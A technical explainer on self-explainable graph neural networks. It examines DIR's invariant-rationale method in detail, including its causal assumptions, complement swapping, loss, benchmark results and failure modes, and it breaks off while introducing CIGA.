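# Self-explainable graph neural networks built on invariant rationales, prototypes and graph kernels

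## What a self-explainable graph network is and what it can show

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that link some of them. In a molecule, for example, the atoms are nodes and the chemical bonds are edges. The network computes a vector for each node from the node and its neighbours, and pools these vectors when the task concerns the whole graph. People use GNNs in drug design and fraud detection, among other fields, but a prediction alone doesn't show which nodes or edges led to it. A self-explainable GNN outputs an explanation along with its prediction, and derives the explanation from components it used to make that prediction.

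### How a graph network reaches a label

Each node starts with a feature vector. In a molecule this can be a row of zeros with a single one that marks the type of atom; where nodes have no natural features, designers often give them all the same constant. The network then runs several rounds of message passing, in which every node collects the current vectors of its neighbours, condenses them into one, and merges the result with its own. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write round $k$ as

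$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}^{(k)}\Big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \mathrm{AGGREGATE}^{(k)}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after round $k$, $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $h_v^{(0)}$ holds its input features. The neighbours have no natural order, so AGGREGATE is usually a sum, a mean or a maximum. After $k$ rounds, a node's vector depends on everything within $k$ steps of it. Pooling merges all the node vectors into one vector for the graph, most simply by adding them. A classifier turns that vector into a probability for each label. Predicting a label for the whole graph in this way is called graph classification. In node classification, every node has its own label, so no pooling is needed.

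Three architectures recur as baselines:

- The graph convolutional network (GCN) averages the vectors of a node and its neighbours and applies a single trainable layer.
- The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which Xu and colleagues proposed, sums the neighbours' vectors with the node's own and applies a small multi-layer network.
- The graph attention network (GAT), from Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, gives each neighbour a learned weight.

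A small example shows the difference between summing and averaging. A "house" of five nodes and six edges consists of a square and a roof node linked to the two upper corners. A single edge joins one lower corner to a tree (a connected graph without cycles) of ten nodes and nine edges. The whole graph has 15 nodes and 16 edges, and the house alone determines its label. Every node starts with the feature 1. In one round of plain summing, each node adds its neighbours' features to its own, so the roof, with two neighbours, gets 3; an upper corner, with three, gets 4; and a tip of the tree, with one, gets 2. Averaging gives every node 1, however many rounds are run, so the result contains no information about the house. Xu and colleagues make the same argument for any graph whose nodes all share one feature. The original GCN avoids this problem because it scales each neighbour by node degree,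 whereas Xu and colleagues use a plain mean.

### Explaining afterwards or from within

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a GNN after training. A typical example is PGExplainer, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues introduced in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020). It freezes the trained GNN and trains a second network to give each edge a probability of belonging to the explanation. It samples subgraphs from these probabilities, feeds them to the frozen GNN, and adjusts the probabilities until the GNN's output on the samples agrees with its output on the full graph. The highest-ranked edges form the explanation. But the GNN made its original prediction from the full graph, and PGExplainer shows only that the selected subgraph would have led to much the same prediction.

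In the most common kind of self-explainable GNN, an extractor first selects a subgraph of the input, called the rationale, and a classifier then predicts the label from that subgraph alone. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, write this as $g(G) = f(q(G))$, where $q$ is the extractor and $f$ is the classifier. Training adjusts both at once. In the house-and-tree graph, a good extractor would pass only the six edges of the house to the classifier.

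The case for building the explanation into a network rests mostly on doubts about post-hoc methods. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, argue that these methods struggle to capture how a trained network actually processes its input, and that they often need a lot of computation. The amount of computation varies widely, though. GNNExplainer, an earlier method, needs a new optimisation for every graph, and Luo and colleagues measured PGExplainer as up to 108 times faster. Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, add that a post-hoc method may pick out features that merely correlate with the task. They also note that building the explanation in often reduces accuracy somewhat.

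Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, are more sceptical. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other, and cite attention weights, which some researchers took for built-in explanations until later tests cast doubt on them. The same caution applies to graphs. The form $f(q(G))$ guarantees that the classifier received nothing outside the rationale, but it guarantees much less about the extractor, which normally scores the edges after message passing over the whole graph. The tree can therefore still affect which edges are selected.

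### What the structural designs deliver

Kakkad and colleagues classify self-explainable GNNs by the kind of constraint that produces the explanation. An information constraint limits how much information the selected subgraph (the rationale) can contain about the input graph, while the model is trained to maximize the information it contains about the label. The constraint doesn't fix the number of edges, so rationales can differ in size from one graph to the next.

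A structural constraint is a restriction in the architecture that requires the model to predict using a subgraph, a set of prototypes or a set of graph filters. The survey lists four such designs. DIR ("discovering invariant rationale") splits each graph into a causal and a non-causal part. ProtGNN scores a graph by its similarity to learned prototypes, each representing a typical case of a class. SEGNN labels a node by finding the labelled nodes most like it. KerGNN compares the neighbourhood of each node with graph filters, which are small graphs with trainable edges and features.

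| Design | Task | What it delivers | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIR | graph classification | a subgraph for one input | instance |
| ProtGNN | graph classification | a set of typical cases, and the input's similarity to each | model (the cases); instance (the similarities) |
| SEGNN | node classification | the K most similar labelled nodes for one node | instance |
| KerGNN | node and graph classification | a set of small graphs, and output values at each node | model (the graphs); instance (the node values) |

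The last column follows a distinction from Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*. An instance-level explanation marks what mattered in the input for one prediction. A model-level explanation describes the patterns the model uses across all inputs. For the house-and-tree graph, DIR would return some of the sixteen edges, ideally those of the house. KerGNN might contain a filter shaped like a house, but the filter is the same for every input, so only the node values show where it matched.

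Whether an instance-level or a model-level explanation is more useful depends on who has to check it. Yuan and colleagues note that instance-level explanations take more expert labour because someone has to examine them graph by graph, but each refers to a real input and is easier to read. A model-level pattern takes less checking, but it may not correspond to any real structure and so may make no sense to a chemist. ProtGNN addresses this by projection, which replaces each learned prototype with the embedding of the nearest real training subgraph.

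### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model computed, and its plausibility is how well it matches what people consider the right reason. The two are easy to confuse, but Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation can have one without the other.

The house-and-tree graph gives an example of each. *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes training data in which 90% of the houses sit on trees, 5% on ladders and 5% on wheels. A network can do well on this data without recognising houses, by answering "house" whenever it finds a tree. If an explanation of that network's prediction marks the six edges of the house, it is plausible but unfaithful, because deleting the house would not change the prediction. An explanation that marks the nine edges of the tree is faithful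 but implausible. It looks wrong to anyone who knows the task, but it would reveal that the network relies on the tree.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should exclude human judgement and human-made reference answers, because both bring in what people think the model should do. Yet a common score for graph explanations, which Luo and colleagues use to evaluate PGExplainer, measures how well the marked edges match the motif that the dataset's makers planted. This score measures plausibility, and it is evidence of faithfulness only if the network relies on the motif. Yuan and colleagues accept the motif as a reasonable stand-in, although they concede that a trained GNN may not have captured the intended rule perfectly. Their view is too generous for data like those of Wu and colleagues. Tests that don't use the motif also have problems. *Enhancing Understanding of Language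 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem because different tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

Azzolin and colleagues analyse the explanations a self-explainable GNN can give under ideal conditions, for extractor-and-classifier models whose training penalises large or information-rich subgraphs. If the model is perfectly accurate and the extractor either keeps or drops each edge, the training objective reaches its minimum exactly when the explanation is a smallest subgraph that gets the same label on its own. If the label is "contains a house", that subgraph is the house. The house is also a sound reason for the label, because adding back any combination of the other ten edges cannot change the label. The result holds for positive cases of any task where the label depends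 on whether a motif is present, which includes much of what people test these models on.

Outside such cases, the smallest subgraph can be nearly uninformative. If a graph contains no house, any single node from it also gets the label "no house", so the explanation is one arbitrary node. Azzolin and colleagues also compare two rules, "the graph has an edge" and "no node is isolated". When a graph satisfies both rules, any single edge explains both, so readers cannot tell from the explanations which rule the model follows.

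The same single edge can also be unfaithful. If the rule is "has an edge", deleting the marked edge from the house-and-tree graph does not change the prediction, because fifteen other edges remain. The explanation is sufficient (the prediction stays the same as long as the marked edge is kept, whatever happens to the rest of the graph) but not necessary (removing the edge does not change the prediction). Azzolin and colleagues show that it scores zero on a measure that requires both. The same problem arises in a graph with two houses if the explanation marks only one of them. The theorem does not cover DIR, which keeps a fixed share of the edges whatever the size of the motif.

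### Two shared datasets

Luo and colleagues built BA-2motifs, a dataset of graphs similar to the house-and-tree graph. Each graph has a random base and one attached motif, either a house or a five-node cycle, and the motif determines the label. The base is a Barabási–Albert graph, which grows one node at a time, with new nodes tending to attach to nodes that already have many links. Luo and colleagues give 800 graphs in their text but 1,000 in their table. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also has 1,000, with 500 in each class. The table lists 25,000 nodes, or 25 per graph, which leaves 20 for the base. It also lists 51,392 edges, probably counting each edge in both directions. If so, each graph has about 26 edges, and the base has about 19, so the base is a tree or nearly one.

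All nodes in BA-2motifs have the same features, so a network can use only the structure to classify the graphs. The three-layer GIN in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* still classified all 200 test graphs correctly, so the dataset is of little use for comparing models' accuracy. It is useful because the motif is known, although a network may not use the whole motif. A house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge across it, so a network could separate the classes by the triangle under the roof. A faithful explanation would then mark only the triangle's three edges, while the reference answer has all six edges of the house.

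MUTAG contains 188 real molecules, all nitro compounds, labeled by whether they cause mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. According to *Literature Review* (2022), a survey of graph kernels in chemistry, 125 are mutagenic and 63 are not, so a model that always predicts "mutagenic" is right 66.5% of the time. The nodes are atoms of seven types, and a molecule has 17.9 atoms on average in the version that Xu and colleagues used.

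With so few molecules, small differences in accuracy mean little. Xu and colleagues split the set into ten parts, tested on each in turn, and reported 89.4% for GIN (standard deviation 5.6) and 85.6% for GCN with mean aggregation (5.8). Each part holds about 18 molecules, so the gap is less than one molecule per part. Both figures are also biased upward, because Xu and colleagues chose the training epoch using the same parts on which they measured accuracy.

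The name "MUTAG" is also used inconsistently. Luo and colleagues use it for a different collection of 4,337 molecules, which other papers call Mutagenicity. *MAGE* (2024) calls that larger set "Mutag" in its table and "Mutagenicity" in its text, while *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) lists the two as separate datasets. The difference between the sets matters for judging explanations. In the larger set, Luo and colleagues treat the chemical groups NO₂ and NH₂ as the motifs of the mutagenic class, and carbon rings as background because they occur in both classes. In the smaller set, every molecule is a nitro compound, so the presence of an NO₂ group alone cannot distinguish the two classes.

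## Splitting a graph into causal and non-causal parts

When 90% of the houses in the training data are attached to trees, a rationale made of tree edges gives a low training loss, so training an extractor and a classifier together can easily produce one. DIR, proposed by Wu and colleagues, discourages such rationales. It combines each rationale with complements from other graphs, where a complement is the part of a graph outside its rationale, and penalises the model if its loss depends on which complement is used.

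### The causal model

DIR rests on an assumption about where labels come from. Every graph $G$ consists of a causal part $C$ and a non-causal part $S$, and $C$ alone determines the label $Y$. In the house-and-tree graph, $C$ is the house and $S$ is the tree. The two parts can still go together, either because $C$ influences $S$ or because some third factor influences both. The tree then predicts the label "house" without having any effect on it, which makes it a spurious pattern. In symbols, the assumption is

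$$Y = f_Y(C), \qquad Y \perp S \mid C$$

The second statement means that, given $C$, $S$ adds no information about the label $Y$. Wu and colleagues assume that both statements hold regardless of how the data is collected, whereas the link between $S$ and $Y$ can change from one dataset to the next.

This suggests testing a model by keeping $C$ fixed and changing $S$. In causal notation, $do(S=s)$ means setting $S$ to the value $s$ by hand and cutting its links to whatever normally determines it. Here, $do(S=\text{wheel})$ would put every motif on a wheel. A model's error rate stays the same across bases if it relies on the motif, but varies if it relies on the base. Earlier methods for finding stable patterns mostly divided the training set into several environments, using prior knowledge or a second algorithm. DIR doesn't need this division because it tries to create the environments itself.

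Some graphs don't fit the assumption that causal and non-causal parts can be separated. Wu and colleagues imagine graphs that each contain several motifs of one type, where the type determines the label but is also correlated with how the motifs are arranged. For example, houses might form a ring and cranes a line. The arrangement is then the spurious pattern, but no separate set of edges contains it, and cutting the ring to remove it can destroy some of the houses. Wu and colleagues put such graphs outside DIR's scope.

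### Selecting the edges

The extractor is a GNN that computes a vector $\mathbf{z}_i$ for each node and scores the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ as

$$M_{ij} = \sigma(\mathbf{z}_i^\top \mathbf{z}_j)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The score approaches 1 when the two vectors are long and point the same way, and equals 0.5 when they are perpendicular. DIR ranks the edges by score and keeps a fixed share $r$ of them as the rationale, and the rest form the complement. A node belongs to each part that contains any of its edges, so it can belong to both.

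The house-and-tree graph has 16 edges. With $r = 0.25$, DIR keeps 4 of them, so even a perfect ranking cannot keep all 6 edges of the house. The classifier might get the triangle under the roof and one more edge. With $r = 0.375$, DIR keeps exactly 6 edges, and a perfect ranking puts the whole house in the rationale and leaves the tree and the edge joining it to the house in the complement. Any larger $r$ forces background edges into the rationale.

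A cut-off of this kind gives the extractor no usable gradient, because a small change in a score usually doesn't change which edges are selected. *GOOD* (2022), a benchmark of graph networks on out-of-distribution data (data from a different distribution than the training data), includes a version of DIR adapted from Wu and colleagues' own code. In this version, training still works because the score of each kept edge also weights the messages that pass along it, so the loss can adjust the score through that weight. The loss can't adjust a dropped edge's score this way, and that score changes only because all edges share the extractor's parameters.

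The code also differs from the formula above. It concatenates the two node vectors and applies a linear layer, so the score depends on which node comes first. Graph libraries usually store an undirected edge once in each direction, so the code can keep one direction and drop the other.

More seriously, information from outside the rationale can reach the classifier. In GOOD's version, the rationale's nodes enter the next network with the vectors that the extractor computed on the whole graph, not their original features. The extractor runs two rounds of message passing, so three of the five house nodes in the house-and-tree graph carry information about the tree: the corner that touches it and that corner's two neighbours in the house. The prediction may therefore still depend on the tree even when the rationale contains exactly the six right edges. Passing on the original features closes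 this gap, and the gradient then reaches the extractor only through the edge weights.

### Swapping the complements

Wu and colleagues describe a memory bank that holds the complements of all training graphs. To imitate $do(S=s)$, DIR draws a complement from the bank and pairs it with the rationale of another graph. Their pseudocode uses a smaller bank that holds only the complements from the current batch (the graphs that one training step processes together). Each complement in turn serves as $s$ for every rationale in the batch.

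This may sound as if DIR detached a house from its tree and attached it to a wheel. In fact it builds no new graph. A second GNN, the encoder, turns the rationale and the complement into two separate vectors, and two classifiers turn these into class scores, or logits. DIR then multiplies the two sets of scores:

$$\hat{y} = \hat{y}_{\tilde{c}} \odot \sigma(\hat{y}_{\tilde{s}})$$

Here $\hat{y}_{\tilde{c}}$ and $\hat{y}_{\tilde{s}}$ are the logits from the rationale and its complement, respectively, and $\odot$ multiplies them class by class. *GOOD* accurately says that DIR "only expands the combination of representations without creating new domains".

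The swap is therefore a weak substitute for $do(S=s)$. The encoder never processes a house on a wheel unless the training data already contain one. The swap also cannot test whether the extractor would still find the house on a different base, because the extractor always works on the original graphs.

Suppose the classes are cycle, house and crane, and the rationale of a house graph gives the logits 1, 2 and 1. On their own, these logits give "house" a probability of 58%. The complement is a tree, and the shortcut classifier (the one that reads complements) has learned to associate trees with houses, so its logits are −2, 2 and −2, with sigmoids of 0.12, 0.88 and 0.12. Multiplying the rationale's logits by these sigmoids gives 0.12, 1.76 and 0.12, which raises the probability of "house" to 72%. If the complement were instead a wheel, which the classifier associated just as strongly with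 cranes, the probability of "house" would fall from 58% to 26%.

Wu and colleagues took this device from work on visual question answering, where a model can often guess the answer from the question without looking at the image. They explain that it helps by lowering the loss for a house on a tree and raising it for a house on a wheel. Graphs with a larger loss contribute more to training, so the model learns mostly from those on which the shortcut fails.

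But the explanation holds only for some logits. If the rationale's logits are −1, 2 and −1, the probability of "house" is 91% from the rationale alone, and the tree lowers it to 77%. Multiplying −1 by 0.12 moves it towards zero, which makes classes with negative logits from both parts more likely. In a two-class task with a single output, the sigmoid is positive, so it cannot change the sign of the logit. The swap can then make a prediction less confident but never reverse it. This applies to Wu and colleagues' network for Molhiv, one of their test datasets.

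### The loss

For each complement $s$, DIR averages the prediction loss over all rationales in the batch. This average is the interventional risk $\mathcal{R}_s$. A batch of 32 graphs, the size that *GOOD* uses for its Motif dataset, gives 32 risks from 1,024 joint predictions. The objective adds their mean to their variance:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{DIR}} = \mathbb{E}_s[\mathcal{R}_s] + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_s(\mathcal{R}_s)$$

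Suppose two models are compared on three complements: a tree, a ladder and a wheel. The first model has risks of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.3, and the second has a risk of 0.5 on each. Both have a mean risk of 0.5, so plain training on these risks would not favor either model. The variances are 0.32 and 0, so DIR's objective is lower for the second model for any positive $\lambda$.

The variance is useful only together with the mean. If a model's rationale logits are all zero, every product is zero and so is the variance, but the model gives every class the same probability.

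A second loss trains the shortcut classifier to predict each graph's label from that graph's own complement. Wu and colleagues stop this loss's gradient from reaching the encoder or the extractor, to keep spurious patterns from shaping the vectors used for the main prediction. They also stop the gradient of $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{DIR}}$ from reaching the shortcut classifier. Otherwise training could lower the variance by making that classifier's output constant, and the swaps would have no effect.

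The steps for one batch are then:

1. Score the edges of each graph and split them into a rationale and a complement.
2. Encode both parts and compute logits for each.
3. Multiply the logits of every rationale by the sigmoids of every complement's logits.
4. Compute one risk per complement, then the mean and the variance of the risks.
5. Update the extractor, the encoder and the rationale classifier with $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{DIR}}$, and the shortcut classifier with its own loss.

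After training, DIR discards the shortcut classifier and predicts from $\hat{y}_{\tilde{c}}$ alone, so most of the extra computation happens during training. *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (2022) proposes a competing method that also selects a subgraph. It notes that the interpretable GNNs in its experiments need more training time and may not suit settings with limited resources.

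### What the theorem covers

Wu and colleagues support the objective with a theorem and its converse. By Theorem 1, if $S$ doesn't influence $C$, then the true labelling function $f_Y$, when given the true causal part, has the lowest possible mean risk and zero variance under every distribution the assumptions allow. This holds because intervening on $S$ doesn't change $C$ or its link to $Y$, so the risk of a function that uses only $C$ cannot depend on $s$.

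Corollary 1 adds the converse, that $f_Y$ is the only function that satisfies the principle, under two conditions. The loss must be strict, meaning that any departure from the right output raises it, and exactly one non-trivial part of the graph must qualify as $C$.

The uniqueness condition fails easily. In BA-2motifs, the triangle under the roof identifies a house as well as the whole motif does, so at least two parts of the graph qualify. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and say they would prefer the smallest such part. Finding it is NP-hard, so they fix the size of the rationale through $r$ instead of searching for the smallest part.

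Even where the part is unique, neither result shows that the extractor finds it. Theorem 1 takes $C$ as given, and the uniqueness proof compares two labelling functions on the same $C$ and shows that the wrong one has the higher loss. Wu and colleagues say that training the whole model "pushes" the rationale towards $C$, but they don't prove this. The theorem also concerns real interventions on $S$, whereas the network trains on products of logits. It justifies the objective as a description of the ideal model but guarantees nothing about the subgraph a trained DIR selects. *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* considers two kinds of spurious correlation and argues that DIR has no out-of-distribution guarantee under either.

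### Accuracy under shift

The main test uses Spurious-Motif, a synthetic dataset that Wu and colleagues built for the purpose. It has 9,000 training, 3,000 validation and 6,000 test graphs. Each graph joins one base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel) to one motif (a cycle, a house or a crane), and the motif determines the label. Node features are random, so only the structure is informative.

In the training set, each motif has a partner base. A motif sits on its partner with probability $b$ and on each of the other two bases with probability $(1-b)/2$. Setting $b = 0.9$ gives the 90%, 5% and 5% split already described for houses. At $b = 1/3$, all bases are equally likely, so the training data are balanced.

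The test set pairs motifs and bases at random. Its graphs are also much larger, with 131 edges on average against 35 in training, because Wu and colleagues wanted to widen the gap between training and test data. The test therefore combines a change in correlation with a change in size, which *GOOD* later separated. The change in size alone seems to reduce accuracy a lot. Even when motifs and bases are uncorrelated in the training data, a model with plain training classifies only 43.0% of the test graphs correctly.

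The other three datasets come from real data:

- MNIST-75sp turns images of handwritten digits into graphs of up to 75 image patches. The test graphs have random noise in their node features.
- Graph-SST2 turns sentences into graphs of words and labels them by sentiment. Wu and colleagues split it by average node degree, which leaves 17.7 words per training graph and 3.5 per test graph.
- Molhiv contains molecules, labelled by whether they inhibit the replication of HIV. The measure here is ROC-AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive molecule above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50.

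The table gives accuracy in percent, except for Molhiv. The "best other method" is the strongest of eight baselines, which include graph attention, pooling methods that keep only high-scoring nodes, and general methods for learning stable patterns.

| Test | Plain training | Best other method | DIR without variance | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious-Motif, balanced | 42.99 | 45.23 | 45.87 | 47.03 |
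| Spurious-Motif, $b=0.5$ | 39.69 | 44.25 | 43.81 | 45.50 |
| Spurious-Motif, $b=0.7$ | 38.93 | 40.45 | 42.69 | 43.36 |
| Spurious-Motif, $b=0.9$ | 33.61 | 35.12 | 37.12 | 39.87 |
| MNIST-75sp | 12.71 | 19.03 | 17.74 | 20.36 |
| Graph-SST2 | 81.44 | 82.54 | 81.74 | 83.29 |
| Molhiv (ROC-AUC) | 76.20 | 75.84 | 76.05 | 77.05 |

DIR has the highest accuracy in every row. At $b = 0.9$ it beats plain training by 6.3 points, a real difference given the small spread between runs (0.56 for DIR, 1.02 for plain training). But DIR still gets six in ten test graphs wrong, and plain training does about as well as guessing, which gives 33.3% with three classes, so it has learned nothing that carries over to the test graphs.

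The gains are harder to judge on real data. DIR scores 20.36% on MNIST-75sp, well above plain training, but this is low for ten classes, and its lead over the best other method is smaller than the spread between runs. On Molhiv, DIR leads plain training by 0.85 points, and the two methods' spreads between runs are 0.57 and 1.14 points.

Without the variance term ($\lambda = 0$), DIR scores 37.12% at $b = 0.9$ and keeps more than half of its advantage over plain training. Wu and colleagues credit the swaps with acting as extra training data, although the swaps add reweighted predictions, not new graphs. The variance term adds an average of 1.57 points on Spurious-Motif and 2.62 points on MNIST-75sp, but the MNIST-75sp scores without it vary by 4.17 points between runs.

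The set-up behind the Spurious-Motif rows favours every method, because Wu and colleagues stopped training and selected models using a validation set without the spurious correlation. Someone who doesn't know which pattern is spurious would have to validate on data with the same bias as the training set.

The experiments also don't show whether DIR loses accuracy when the test graphs resemble the training graphs. Three of the datasets contain a deliberate shift, and Wu and colleagues used only the official split for Molhiv. *GOOD* later tested this on its own Motif dataset, where DIR reached 73.5% accuracy, compared with 92.1% for plain training.

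### Choosing $r$ and $\lambda$

Wu and colleagues list the values they used but give no rule for choosing them. The last column follows from $r$ and the average size of the test graphs.

| Dataset | $r$ | $\lambda$ | Edges per test graph | Edges in the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious-Motif | 0.25 | 0.01 | 131.1 | about 33 |
| MNIST-75sp | 0.8 | 0.0001 | 540.4 | about 432 |
| Graph-SST2 | 0.6 | 100 | 4.9 | about 3 |
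| Molhiv | 0.8 | 0.001 | 55.6 | about 44 |

The share $r$ has to be large enough for the causal part to fit in the smallest graphs, so the rationales of larger graphs include a lot of background. An average training graph in Spurious-Motif has 35 edges, so a house, which has 6, needs an $r$ of at least 0.17, and 0.25 leaves a little room. In an average test graph, an $r$ of 0.25 keeps 33 edges. At most 6 of these can belong to the house, so even a perfect ranking would give a rationale that is more than four-fifths background. No single $r$ suits both sets, because a house takes up only about 5% of an average test graph.

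A large $r$ makes the rationale less informative. On MNIST-75sp, the rationale contains 432 of 540 edges, so readers learn little about what mattered. The designer also has to know roughly how big the causal part is before training, and for a new molecular task often nobody knows. *GOOD* treats $r$ as the one setting to tune for DIR and picks it by validation score, but the share of edges that predicts best may not match the size of the causal part.

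The values of $\lambda$ differ by a factor of a million. In the earlier example, a variance of 0.32 would add 0.00003 to the loss with the MNIST-75sp value and 32 with the Graph-SST2 value, compared with a mean of 0.5. Wu and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on each dataset and found that DIR beats the best baseline over a fairly wide range. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, DIR reduces to the version without the variance term. When $\lambda$ is too large, accuracy drops sharply because the variance outweighs the prediction loss. A sensible search therefore covers several powers of ten and includes zero, to check whether the variance term helps at all.

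### Do the selected edges match the motif?

The motif is known in Spurious-Motif, so Wu and colleagues could check the rationales against it using Precision@5, the share of the five highest-scoring edges that belong to the motif. With balanced training data, DIR scores 0.257, and the two best pooling methods score 0.212 and 0.215. At $b = 0.9$, DIR falls to 0.192 and the best pooling method to 0.148.

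DIR's lead is consistent, but a score of 0.257 means that about three in four of its top edges lie outside the true motif. If Wu and colleagues measured this on the test graphs, random picks would score about 0.05, so the extractor has learned something about the motifs. Still, a user who took the top five edges as the reason for the label would mostly see background, and the full rationale contains many more than five edges.

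Wu and colleagues also applied the post-hoc method GNNExplainer to plainly trained networks. At $b = 0.7$ it scores 0.167, against 0.247 for DIR. They take the low score as a sign that those networks had learned the bias. That is probably right, but GNNExplainer may then have explained a biased model faithfully. The comparison shows that DIR's rationales are more plausible, but not which of the two explanations is closer to what its model computed.

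When DIR is trained on Spurious-Motif, the variance term first rises and then falls almost to zero. Precision climbs steeply during the rise and slowly afterwards, and the rationales halfway through training already look much like the final ones. Wu and colleagues divide training into an "adaption" stage, in which the extractor learns what to select, and a "fitting" stage, in which the classifier learns to use it. It is therefore worth inspecting the rationales early, since later epochs are unlikely to change them much.

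A variance near zero is also poor evidence of a causal rationale, because it reached that level while most of the top edges were still wrong. The multiplication is one possible explanation. Suppose the classifier gives the correct class a logit of 40 and the others 0. Even if a wheel then multiplies that 40 by 0.12, the correct class keeps a probability of 98%, so the loss stays close to zero whichever complement is used. Any rationale that lets the classifier fit the training labels with such large logits will bring the variance close to zero, even one full of background edges.

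### What remains in the complement

If the split works as intended, the complement should be of little use for predicting labels on the test set. Wu and colleagues checked this by testing the shortcut classifier alone. It scored 33.4% on Spurious-Motif with $b = 0.9$ and had a ROC-AUC of 51.1 on Molhiv, both close to chance.

On Graph-SST2, however, the 40% of edges that DIR labels non-causal give 81.1% accuracy on their own. This is only 2.2 points below DIR, which keeps the other 60%, and almost equal to plain training on the full graph. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap between the two classifiers to overfitting to spurious features, but its small size is more striking. Sentiment may be spread over many words, so that no single part of the sentence causes the label alone, or information may leak between the parts through shared nodes and message passing. The rationales they visualize,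 which highlight "majestic achievement" or "worst dialogue", look convincing, but the model could apparently have done almost as well with the rest of the graph.

A final limit is that the memory bank holds only complements from the training data. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that DIR may therefore fail on a base it has never encountered, such as a star. Results on GOOD's *Leaderboard* support this, with 40.0% for DIR and 63.8% for plain training on test graphs with new bases. Wu and colleagues suggest adding likely patterns to the bank by hand, or perturbing the features of the complements if only the features will change. Where neither is possible, they propose storing the training rationales and searching each test graph for similar subgraphs.

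## When the causal split finds the wrong subgraph

DIR uses its current split of each graph to create the swaps, and then uses the swaps to improve the split. This works only if the first split is roughly right. Otherwise DIR keeps the tree and swaps the house. The complements also have to vary enough independently of the rationales. If every house in the training data sits on a tree and every cycle on a ladder, no graph shows whether the motif or the base matters. Finally, the label has to depend on the rationale alone. If the base also affected it, a rationale with a swapped complement would often have the wrong label.

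### How a wrong split confirms itself

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, study what happens when the first split is wrong. They use "two-piece graphs", each made of a causal part and a spurious part. The causal part matches the label with a fixed probability, while the spurious part's probability of matching it depends on the environment, meaning the circumstances in which people collected the data. In one example, the causal part mismatches the label in 25% of graphs in every environment, and the spurious part mismatches it in 10% of graphs in one environment and 20% in another. In the pooled data, the spurious part mismatches the label in only 15% of graphs.

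Suppose there are 400 such graphs, with "house" and "cycle" as the labels and trees and ladders as the bases. The motif matches the label in 300 graphs and the base matches it in 340. Only the base matches in 85 graphs, and only the motif in 45. If the extractor selects the base, the classifier's error rate can be as low as 15%, compared with 25% if it selects the motif. A classifier that read the whole graph would do no better, because its best rule is to predict the label that matches the base whenever the motif and base disagree.

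The extractor therefore selects the tree, and the house becomes the complement. DIR pairs each tree with houses and cycles from other graphs and keeps the label of the graph that supplied the tree. In these pairs the tree still matches the label 85% of the time, but the motif matches it only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. The swaps reinforce the initial choice of the tree because they make the motif useless for predicting the label. If the extractor had started with the motif, the swaps would have reinforced that choice by making the base useless instead.

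DIR's variance penalty doesn't help here. The two classes are equally common and mirror each other, so if the classifiers treat both classes alike, a house as complement raises the average loss as much as a cycle does. The variance is then zero for either split, and DIR favours the tree because its mean loss is lower. Building new graphs instead of multiplying class scores, as DIR does, wouldn't fix this, because Chen and colleagues prove their result for swaps that assemble complete graphs.

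In Spurious-Motif, unlike in this example, the motif fully determines the label. The house is therefore always the better predictor, but a GNN may still learn the tree first. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Graph Neural Networks via Learning Disentangled Causal Substructure*, show this with CMNIST-75sp, a set of graphs made from images of digits on coloured backgrounds. The digit's shape always determines the label, but in most training graphs the colour matches the label too. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on test graphs with unrelated colours. A GCN scores 50.4% on them when the colour matches the label in 80% of the training graphs, 29.0% when it matches in 90%, and 13.5% when it matches in 95%.

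### Two ways a base can go with a label

*Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* sets out two standard assumptions about where a spurious pattern comes from. With $C$, $S$ and $Y$ as before and $E$ for the environment, they are

$$\text{FIIF: } S = f(C, E) \qquad\qquad \text{PIIF: } S = f(Y, E)$$

With fully informative invariant features (FIIF), the motif influences the base, so the base is informative about the label only through the motif, as DIR assumes. With partially informative invariant features (PIIF), the label itself influences the base. This could happen if chemists who find an active compound then make many more molecules with the same scaffold (the molecule's core structure).

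The two assumptions differ in practice only if the labels are noisy, because when the motif determines the label without error, anything that depends on the label also depends on the motif. When labels are noisy, the tree can predict the label better than the house under PIIF, as in the 400 graphs, but never under FIIF.

CIGA, the method proposed in the same paper, handles both cases by comparing graphs that share a label. Two "house" graphs from different environments may sit on different bases, but they have the house in common. CIGA therefore looks for rationales that are as similar as possible within a class:

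$$\max\ I(\hat{G}_c; Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{G}_c \in \arg\max\ I(\hat{G}_c; \tilde{G}_c \mid Y)$$
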